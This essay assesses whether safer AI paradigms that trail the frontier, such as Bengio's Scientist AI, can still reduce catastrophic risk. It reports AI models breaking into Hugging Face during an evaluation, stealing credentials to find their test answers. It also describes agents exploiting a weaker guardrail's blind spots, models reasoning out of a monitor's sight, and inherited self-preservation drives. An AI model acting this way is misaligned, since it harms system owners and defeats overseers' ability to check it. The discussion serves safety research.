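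The other way is to train on answers written by a frontier model, a method loosely called distillation. The article's low-confidence estimate is that this can cut the computation needed for broad capability several-fold, but probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap. It can save far more on a narrow set of skills. On one mathematics benchmark, models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, matched others that had used hundreds of times as much computation or more. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, and the smallest fall well short of the original model even on those tests. On a mathematics competition where DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

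This kind of training is also very cheap. About 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^20 operations. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by assuming that a chip does useful work at 15 to 35 per cent of its top speed and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, the training would cost about $1,000 to $4,000, not counting the cost of generating the answers.

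An alternative paradigm can use these shortcuts only where its methods overlap with the frontier's. A neurosymbolic system can use an open model as its neural component. LawZero could also save a great deal by starting from one. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that learning to imitate people is a source of hidden goals, including a drive for self-preservation. A Scientist AI built from an existing language model might inherit the goals it is supposed to lack, so the shortcut that saves the most may also weaken the reason for building it.

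The falling price of AI helps every paradigm, because a laboratory can use a frontier model to write code, label data or draft proofs. According to Epoch AI, the price of using a model at a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Lower prices don't bring a trailing paradigm's own system any closer to the frontier, which also advances. They matter more for jobs that need a fixed level of skill, which quickly become cheaper once any system can do them.

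### What these budgets can and cannot buy

Public research budgets can easily cover comparisons at modest scale. By Denain and Wu's method, a run with the largest model and the most data in the xLSTM study would cost between about $100,000 and $500,000. A UK lab could afford several a year alongside hundreds of smaller runs, enough to draw the scaling curves that the main alternative paradigms still lack. But Grok 4's training run was about 6,000 times larger than the biggest of these, so the curves would have to be extrapolated far beyond the data.

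Public money can also pay for tools and trials whose value doesn't depend on training a large model. ARIA is funding open-source software for writing and checking formal models. One of its teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. This work mostly needs engineers and people who know the industry, and £59 million can pay for many of them.

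LawZero's government money is enough for something more ambitious, such as the proof of concept it hopes will persuade companies to adopt its method. If half of the full amount went to computing, LawZero would have about $108 million for it, a little over a fifth of the cost of Grok 4. Spending all of that on one run would leave no computing for the experiments that show what to train. If LawZero divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with about a tenth for final runs, it would have roughly $11 million for the model itself. By the formula, frontier runs were that size about 2.4 years before Grok 4.

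None of the public budgets could pay for both a frontier-scale training run and the experiments behind it, or for keeping up year after year. Offering a large model to the public would add further costs. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, but those customers brought in $16.29 billion. A trailing system would have to attract paying customers while better models were on sale, or a government would have to cover its running costs as well as its research.

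## The argument that only the frontier matters for catastrophe

Most alternative paradigms will probably stay years behind the frontier because they lack funding. Sceptics go further and conclude that an alternative that trails the frontier cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if it fails in different ways from frontier systems. Their argument has three premises.

1. A catastrophe would come from the most capable systems.
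2. A safer but weaker system will not displace them.
3. A weaker system cannot stop them or defend people against them.

If all three premises are true, an alternative could work perfectly when the frontier systems failed and still not prevent the catastrophe. The best support for the premises comes from writers who were mostly addressing other questions, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

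### Where the danger would come from

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, gives the usual reason for focusing on the frontier. He thinks that above some level of intelligence, a system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, so people get only one try at running a system that capable. Below that level, they can survive and learn from their mistakes. Frontier systems will reach that level first. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he accepts that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful systems with the wrong aims were running on a server farm.

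This argument is about an absolute level of capability, and frontier models are only the first to reach it. Yudkowsky himself expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker actors. On Epoch AI's figures, open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If that gap held and a frontier model reached a dangerous level in January, anyone could probably download a similar one before the end of the year.

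This makes hedging harder in one way, because the protection would have to work against many systems controlled by many people. But the later systems would trail the frontier of their time, so a defender would have less catching up to do. An alternative paradigm could also reach the dangerous level while still trailing the frontier. Dung and Mai warn that a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people into giving it more tools, even if it began without goals, and that people could misuse it.

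Weaker systems can also do harm when they are used widely or carelessly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, gives an example of each. Navigation apps only recommend routes, but so many drivers follow them that they change the traffic, and drivers who each take their own fastest route can slow everybody down. The trading firm Knight Capital ran automated software that traded too fast for people to find the fault before the losses mounted. Neither program needed anything like general intelligence. An army that ran thousands of drones on identical software would face a similar risk on a larger scale, because one hacker might take over the whole fleet.

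Bad traffic and trading losses fall far short of a global catastrophe, though. For weak systems to cause one, they would probably have to control weapons or vital infrastructure, and people would have to be unable to switch them off. Christiano thinks it quite possible that an AI takeover would come sooner if people had already let AI systems control killer robots, but he puts the difference at less than a year. So it is reasonable to claim that most of the risk lies at the frontier, but the premise that all of it does is too strong.

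### The safety tax

A safety tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safe, which is mostly performance but can also be money or time. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. Dung and Mai's rule against building anything better than the AI of 2010 is the extreme case of a high tax.

Some safety techniques put little burden on developers or even benefit them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model less likely to insult its users and better at following instructions, both of which companies want for commercial reasons. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to have a high alignment tax, which they think private laboratories are unlikely to accept because they would risk falling behind.

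Bengio thinks the tax could be negative. He told 80,000 Hours that, given the same data and computing power, he would expect Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model, because a system that learns what causes what should cope better when the world changes. LawZero plans to test this by training models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and comparing each with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. That would measure the tax directly, though only at a small scale.

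A test that takes less compute is to retrain an existing model with the new objective. But most of the open models the team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score after retraining is therefore poor evidence of a safety tax.

Companies might not adopt an alternative approach even if it performed as well as their current one and was no more expensive. Bengio said competition makes it hard for them to spare attention, more than money, for a slightly different way of doing things. This is one reason LawZero is starting with a guardrail that companies can add to their existing systems.

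### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern gives a general reason to expect a high tax for systems that only answer questions. He compares tool AI, which gives people information and leaves the acting to them, with agent AI, which acts for itself. Both may calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool such as a navigation app displays the result, while an agent such as a self-driving car acts on it.

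His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a human check takes a share *h* of the total time, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. As the machine improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and at some point the owner does better with an agent that doesn't wait for a person, even if it is worse in other ways.

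Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a chemical breaks down, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need about a thousand readings if the temperatures were random, but only ten if it could choose each one to halve the remaining range. He offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases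 acting doesn't help.

That proof doesn't account for what it takes to build the agent. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training by prediction currently works better than reinforcement learning, which is harder to do. He also said that a good predictor can estimate how much it would learn from any experiment, so it could choose useful experiments without goals of its own. But people would still have to run those experiments, which would reintroduce the delay.

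A tool could also lead to an agent without anyone setting out to build one. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal. The AI is one of the most effective resources its owner has, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

Gwern acknowledges Eric Drexler's rival argument, made in 2019, that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. So far the market looks more like Gwern's prediction. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the companies' push for agents to business sense, because users want them. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". Bengio's own plans now include an agent built on top of the predictor. If that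 agent keeps the predictor's safety properties, Gwern's argument is much weaker against Scientist AI, but the plan depends on a step that nobody has yet shown to work.

### How large a lead safety needs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the safety tax. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Choosing complete safety therefore sets a team back as much as losing one unit of capability.

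Suppose one team always chooses complete safety and its only rival has a capability of 2.

| Rival's safety level | Rival's score | Capability the fully safe team needs | Lead it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | More than 3.0 | More than 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | More than 2.5 | More than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | More than 2.2 | More than 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | More than 2.0 | Any lead |

A fully safe team needs a capability lead of 1 − *s* to win, where *s* is the rival's safety level and 1 − *s* is the share of precautions the rival skips. It never wins if it trails, even against an equally careful rival.

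The rival's choice depends on how much it minds losing. In the paper, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that both teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it doesn't, the leader wins and the rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting is therefore better for the rival only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

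With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. To be completely safe and still win, the leader needs a lead at least as large as the enmity.

Adding more teams raises the risk further. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 23 per cent with two teams and 45 per cent with five. Knowing teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. Today's developers are closest to the last case, since they publish their test scores.

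In this model, a laboratory that trails and refuses to cut corners has no effect on the race. The other laboratories don't fear losing to it, so it doesn't push them to take risks, but it doesn't make them safer either. Paying for it to catch up could even do harm if it then began to compete like the rest.

The model is an illustration and can't be used to estimate the actual risk. It has one race with one winner, a fixed trade-off between safety and capability, and values of *µ* and *e* that nobody has measured for AI. It does show why good intentions might not be enough. Goldman reports that, according to Bengio, many leaders at the major laboratories share his concerns, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good.

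### What could change the winner

Governments and customers can change the rules of this race. If a law required a safety level of at least 0.8, a fully safe team would need a lead of just over 0.2 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, build trust by sharing their discoveries, or agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow. They also suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. This could be a reason to fund an alternative paradigm, because a developer would gain nothing by leaving honesty out if Bengio is right that honest systems will be at least as capable.

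The paper doesn't include legal liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster also loses as much as it would have gained from a successful AI. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.9. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.5, where its expected gain would only just cover its expected penalty. A penalty due after a global catastrophe would come too late, so liability could have this effect only through earlier penalties for smaller accidents or failed safety tests.

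Some buyers may also prefer a weaker system. A hospital that has to justify its decisions might choose one whose reasoning its doctors can check. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. But the buyers whose use of AI poses the least risk are likely to switch first. If hospitals and schools moved to a safer system while armies and trading firms stayed with the frontier, the safer system could win most of the market but remove a much smaller share of the risk.

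Developers paused some of their own work in 2026, but a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to carry on. An agreed halt would deal with this by covering everybody. Christiano calls it a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was smaller. Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

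Dung and Mai put some hope in publicly funded projects, which don't face the same commercial pressure and could accept a high safety tax. They also think political action is needed to make others willing to accept it. A public project can build a safer system at a loss, but it can't make anyone else use it. The premise that a safer system won't displace the frontier therefore holds in today's market, but governments could change that by acting together. They might find that easier if a usable substitute already existed.

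### Whether a weaker system can stop a stronger one

Yudkowsky argues that a safe system does not by itself stop dangerous ones. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to use AI to perform a "pivotal act", one very large action that keeps everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required.

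He then argues that no weak system could perform such an act, or in his words, "There are no pivotal weak acts." People can't do it unaided because others who are about as capable oppose it. A system that could do it for them would have to work out things they could not, and a system that capable is no longer weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

This argument applies to systems whose safety comes from being weak. Scientist AI and formal verification are meant to make systems safe by design, so that they could become more capable without becoming more dangerous. Yudkowsky agrees that a successful system would have to be capable of killing everybody, with a design that prevents it from doing so. But a well-designed system that trails the frontier by several years might still be too weak to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe.

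He also treats opposition as the main reason people have not already made the world safe, but the obstacle is often cost. Experts know how to check software for security flaws, for instance, but no one can afford to have them check all the software that banks and power companies run. A system no cleverer than those experts could do far more of this work if it were cheap enough. This would make an attack by a stronger system harder, even though it would not be a pivotal act.

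Yudkowsky says at one point that nothing like a weak pivotal act exists, and at another that none is known although people have looked. The second claim is better supported, because a failed search is some evidence that no such act exists but can't establish it.

Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none were decisive. Well-behaved AI systems could speed up AI safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, or use up what he calls "free energy", meaning opportunities that a hostile system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Unguarded computers and unpatched software are plausible examples of free energy.

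Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year for five years, after which better safety methods reduce it to nearly zero. The total risk is then 41 per cent. If weaker systems cut the annual risk by a third and shorten the period of risk to four years, the total falls to 24 per cent, even though they don't stop anyone from building any system.

The result depends on the dangerous period ending. If it continued, the total risk would reach 87 per cent after 30 years, even at the lower annual rate. The main disagreement is over how it could end. Yudkowsky thinks that new developers will keep arriving until a pivotal act stops them, so smaller measures only delay catastrophe. Christiano expects AI to become very useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which would give people a way to end the period without such an act.

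Christiano also has a political objection. A laboratory powerful enough to destroy the world's chips could also dictate terms to every government, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks they would respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky assumes. Ordinary policy would have to be unusually successful to restrict dangerous AI, but Christiano considers that much more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival.

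Christiano is more convincing on whether one decisive act is necessary, but his reply supports the case for trailing paradigms only in part, because he was writing about well-behaved AI in general and the contributions he lists need different levels of capability. A system that is years behind might find few of the openings that a frontier system could exploit. It would also struggle to contribute to safety research on systems it can't understand, though it could still help by checking others' work if Christiano is right that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field.

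### Which premise carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that a weaker system cannot stop or defend against frontier systems. Even if frontier systems are the only source of danger and no safer system ever takes a customer from them, an alternative that can block their harmful actions, or give people enough warning to do so, still reduces the risk. The claim that safer systems won't displace frontier ones can't support the conclusion alone, and a binding agreement among governments could make that claim false. If weaker systems turn out to be dangerous too, an alternative has more systems to defend against, but some of them are easier to match.

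For the conclusion to hold without exception, every protective job would have to need frontier-level capability, which proof checkers already make doubtful. Governments and buyers would have to be unable to keep frontier systems out of any setting where they could do catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities would have to arrive too suddenly for research done with weaker systems to help. The alternative paradigm would have to trail permanently, because one that developers can scale up later may be worth keeping in the meantime.

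A single exception refutes the argument in this absolute form, but it doesn't make a trailing paradigm a good hedge, because the jobs that paradigm can do may address only a small part of the risk.

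## How capable a trailing system must be depends on its job

A proof checker and a system that has to outwit a hostile AI could both protect people, but they need very different levels of capability. Each protective job has a role threshold, the lowest capability at which a system can do it, and some of these thresholds rise as frontier systems improve.

### Fixed and rising thresholds

The capability a job requires stays fixed when the job's difficulty doesn't depend on other AI systems. Software that balances an electricity grid has to deal with power stations, cables and the weather, which don't get harder to manage when a company releases a better language model. The same is true of a program that screens molecules as possible drugs, because the chemistry doesn't change.

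Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that AI models' scores on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about seven months. Furniture assembly did not get harder in that time, so the lag only delayed the open models' progress on the task.

When a job is difficult because of the frontier system itself, the capability needed to do it rises as frontier systems improve. A monitor that can catch this year's best model in a lie may miss the lies of next year's model, even if the monitor has also improved.

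Suppose a trailing system always has the capability that the frontier had *L* years earlier. If a job requires a fixed level of capability, the trailing system can do it *L* years after frontier systems first could. Suppose instead that a job requires a system to be no more than *d* points below the current frontier, which gains *v* points a year. The trailing system is *vL* points behind, so it can do the job only if *L* is at most *d*/*v*. If the lag is longer, waiting doesn't help unless the lag shrinks or the frontier slows down.

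Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough estimate of *v*. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4, which is a gain of about 13 points a year. At that rate, a monitor that could work from 8 points below the frontier (a hypothetical figure) could trail by about seven months.

### What a system one to three years behind can do

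METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success.

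A system's lag in October 2026 corresponds roughly to these earlier frontier models:

| Lag | Frontier model of that time | Capabilities Index | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| 20 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 142 | About 1 hour |
| About 3 years | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | About 4 minutes |

A system one year behind can therefore do a good deal of skilled work, while one three years behind can manage only short tasks. By the spending formula, LawZero would trail by 3.6 years, about as far back as the release of GPT-4. A UK lab would trail by 4.4 years, closer to GPT-3.5, whose time horizon was about 36 seconds.

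Most protective jobs need a success rate far above 50 per cent, and a system can handle only shorter tasks at that level of reliability. GPT-4's time horizon at 80 per cent success was 37 seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, METR first estimated 14.5 hours at 50 per cent but about an hour at 80 per cent. The capability threshold for a role therefore has to include a level of reliability. A grid controller can't be wrong most of the time, but a program that looks for software flaws can be if somebody checks its findings.

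How soon a trailing system passes a fixed threshold depends on how quickly it improves. METR (2026) estimated that frontier models' horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would mean a 17-fold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the same update, gives about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the tenfold figure is safer to use.

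Suppose a job needs a system that can complete eight-hour tasks half the time, and the trailing system, like GPT-4, can do that only with four-minute tasks. If the trailing paradigm improves as fast as the frontier did, the 120-fold increase in task length would take 2.1 years at tenfold growth a year, or 4.4 years at threefold. A lab with a fixed budget would improve more slowly. It falls about nine months further behind the frontier each year, so it makes only about three months of frontier progress in that time. Even if the frontier grew tenfold a year, the lab would need almost nine years.

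The best evidence on trailing systems comes from open models, whose lag is much shorter. Since January 2026 they have averaged 8 points below the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

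Nearly all these models share the frontier's paradigm, so they show what a system at a given level of capability can do, but not how soon Scientist AI or a neurosymbolic system would reach that level.

### Which jobs a trailing system could do

The table starts with jobs whose thresholds stay fixed and ends with those whose thresholds rise fastest.

| Job | Where the difficulty comes from | Does the threshold rise with the frontier? |
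|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Rules of logic | No |
| Controlling an electricity grid | Physics, equipment and weather | No, unless someone attacks the grid |
| Screening molecules for drugs | Chemistry | No |
| Replacing a withdrawn office assistant | The work and its users' habits | Slowly, as people hand over harder work |
| Defending computer networks | Attackers and the defenders' own mistakes | Partly |
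| Blocking an agent's harmful actions | Judging harm, and any attempt to hide it | Partly, and fully if the agent resists |
| Detecting a frontier system's deception | The system being watched | Yes |
| Stopping a hostile frontier system | The system being fought | Yes, probably to parity or beyond |

Drug screening is among the jobs best suited to a trailing system, even though frontier models may do it better. Bengio and colleagues argue that most scientific work concerns one field at a time, so narrow systems trained in that field might be enough for now. A trailing system is good enough for patients if it finds a drug that works, though a company racing its rivals to a drug might still want the best system on the market.

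### Why cyber defence is partly fixed

Cyber defence is harder to classify because it combines several jobs. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. It used a malicious dataset to run its own code, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that its models had taken these actions during an evaluation. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were trying to find the answers to their tests.

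The defenders used a weaker type of system than the attackers' developer had available. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. This analysis established the order of events, which credentials the attackers had touched and which activity was a decoy, in hours instead of the usual days.

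This is good evidence that a trailing system can help investigate an attack. The defenders mainly needed to read the many traces the attackers had left. It is weaker evidence that a trailing system can prevent an attack, since the intruders had already taken credentials. GLM-5.2 was also only months behind the frontier, so we can't tell from this case whether a system three years behind could have done the same work.

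Many of the repairs needed no AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each program only the access it needs, replacing credentials often and isolating anything that runs code. These measures don't depend on how clever the attacker is, although a better attacker will find more of the places where they are missing.

How capable a system must be to find flaws before an attacker does depends on how capable the attacker is. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. By October 2026 that model was eight months old, so a system eight months behind could do very useful work. But Mozilla then gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous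 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of the increase may reflect extra effort by Mozilla, but a defender with only the older model would probably have left many flaws for an attacker with the newer one to find.

Defenders also have less time to install fixes. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and attack users who haven't installed it. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. A trailing model can now do this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 per release.

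Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted with him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because criminals, unlike hospitals, can change their tactics in a week. The critic has the better argument about prevention, since a defence that works today may not work against next month's attack. Delangue's view holds for ordinary repairs, which would stop many attackers at once.

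A defender doesn't always have to match the frontier, because most attackers don't have the best models either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that open models trail by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A paradigm that trails by three years gives its users no such head start, because attackers can already download something better.

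Cyber defence therefore belongs in the middle of the table. The capability needed to secure systems and investigate attacks is fairly stable, but finding flaws before attackers do and responding in time get harder as attackers improve.

### Why monitoring gets harder

Only some of a guardrail's work gets harder as the agent it watches becomes more capable. Recognising that an action would delete a hospital's patient records takes no more intelligence when a cleverer agent proposes it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it watches because it specialises in predicting harm.

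Bengio also said that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could look for actions the guardrail wrongly considers safe. It could do this especially well if it had been trained to anticipate the guardrail's responses and had seen which actions were rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect.

He proposes two remedies. The guardrail can estimate the uncertainty in its own answer and reject an action when that uncertainty is high. Developers can also train the agent and guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. A small lab can use the first remedy on another company's agent but not the second. With the first, a weaker guardrail will have high uncertainty more often and block more harmless actions. Some of the harm from trailing would then be a less useful agent, and a company might switch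 the guardrail off.

The company running the agent can lower the threshold by limiting what the agent may do. If the agent can only choose from a short list of approved actions, the guardrail has fewer possibilities to judge. If the agent has to supply a formal proof with its code, a simple proof checker can do part of the monitoring. Experiments with weak overseers, covered later, test the limits of such arrangements.

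Detecting deception is harder because the evidence may be inside the system. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a weaker monitor can read it. The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less there is to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a task OpenAI's model could complete without written reasoning. It roughly estimates that Astra has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take humans 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier forecast that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra scored near the top of the test's range, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning can now miss more of how a model reaches its answers.

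Stopping a hostile frontier system is at the bottom of the table because that system could use all its abilities against the defender. Bengio and colleagues suggest that defending humanity against a rogue superintelligence may require a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent built on Scientist AI would need about as much computing power as state-of-the-art systems, which is more than his nonprofit can afford. This job should not count as a benefit of a paradigm that trails by years.

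### When a trailing system is dangerous itself

Harmful tasks can have fixed thresholds too. A flaw in an old hospital computer doesn't get harder to exploit as AI improves, so a trailing system will eventually be able to exploit it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the numbers that make up the model, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

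AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It stalled at around step 11, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 got. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack could be harder. But a full run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards.

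An alternative paradigm could create similar risks even if its own goals were harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. The added danger depends on which other systems those actors could already get. If the alternative is three years behind the frontier and good open models are only months behind, an attacker gains little by using it. The added danger grows if the new paradigm catches up or is unusually good at one harmful task.

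### Putting the thresholds into a risk estimate

The earlier formula for the value of a hedge, *p* × *q* × *s*, used *q* for the chance that the alternative works and is in place. Role thresholds make it useful to split that chance in two:

risk removed = *p* × *q* × *r* × *m*

Here *p* is the chance that the frontier paradigm fails catastrophically, *q* is the chance that the alternative does not fail with it, and *r* is the chance that the alternative then meets the role threshold in time. *m*, which replaces *s*, is the share of the loss that the alternative averts if it meets the threshold.

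With invented inputs of *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.5, the alternative reduces risk by 0.9 percentage points. The reduction would be 3 points if the alternative were certain to meet the threshold (*r* = 1), and zero if it couldn't meet the threshold (*r* = 0), however different its failures are.

Lag affects *r* but not *p*. It has no direct effect on *q*, which depends on whether the two paradigms fail in the same circumstances. It also doesn't change *m* as defined here, because *m* assumes that the system can already do the job.

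The value of *r* depends on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the frontier. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years and frontier systems can already do a job with a fixed threshold. An alternative that stays three years behind can do the job for the last seven years, so *r* is 0.7 and, with the other inputs unchanged, the alternative removes 2.1 points of risk. If the job requires a system within one year of the frontier, the same alternative can never do it and *r* is 0. A lab with a fixed budget might not reach even the fixed threshold within the ten years, because it would need about 12 years to make three years of frontier progress.

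A job with a high *r* may still have little value, because the easiest jobs may prevent little of the loss. Suppose a proof checker is certain to be capable enough but would avert only 2 per cent of the damage, while a system meant to stop a hostile AI has a 2 per cent chance of being capable enough but would avert 90 per cent. With the same *p* and *q*, each removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk. A funder can't simply add these figures across all the jobs one system might do, because several jobs may prevent the same loss. The funder also has to subtract any risk the alternative creates. In the first example, where the benefit was 0.9 percentage points, one extra percentage point of risk from misuse would leave people slightly worse off.

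## Whether a different paradigm really fails differently

A trailing system that is good enough for its job still reduces no risk if it fails in the same circumstances as the frontier system it should cover for. In the risk formula, *q* is the chance that it doesn't fail in those circumstances, and people who fund alternative paradigms tend to assume that a different design makes *q* large. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about programs written by separate teams, and two researchers tested it and found it false.

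### The arithmetic of independence

Dung and Mai start with a case in which ten protections each fail one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. The chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, the same as with a single protection.

A little correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose that a single cause, such as an AI that can deceive every protection, defeats all ten one time in a hundred. The chance of disaster is then at least one in a hundred, which is 100 million times what it would be if the protections failed independently. An eleventh protection with the same weakness would not bring the chance below one in a hundred.

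A hedge involves only two systems. If the frontier system and the alternative each fail with probability *f*, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that the alternative still works when the frontier system has failed is

*q* = (1 − *f*)(1 − *ρ*)

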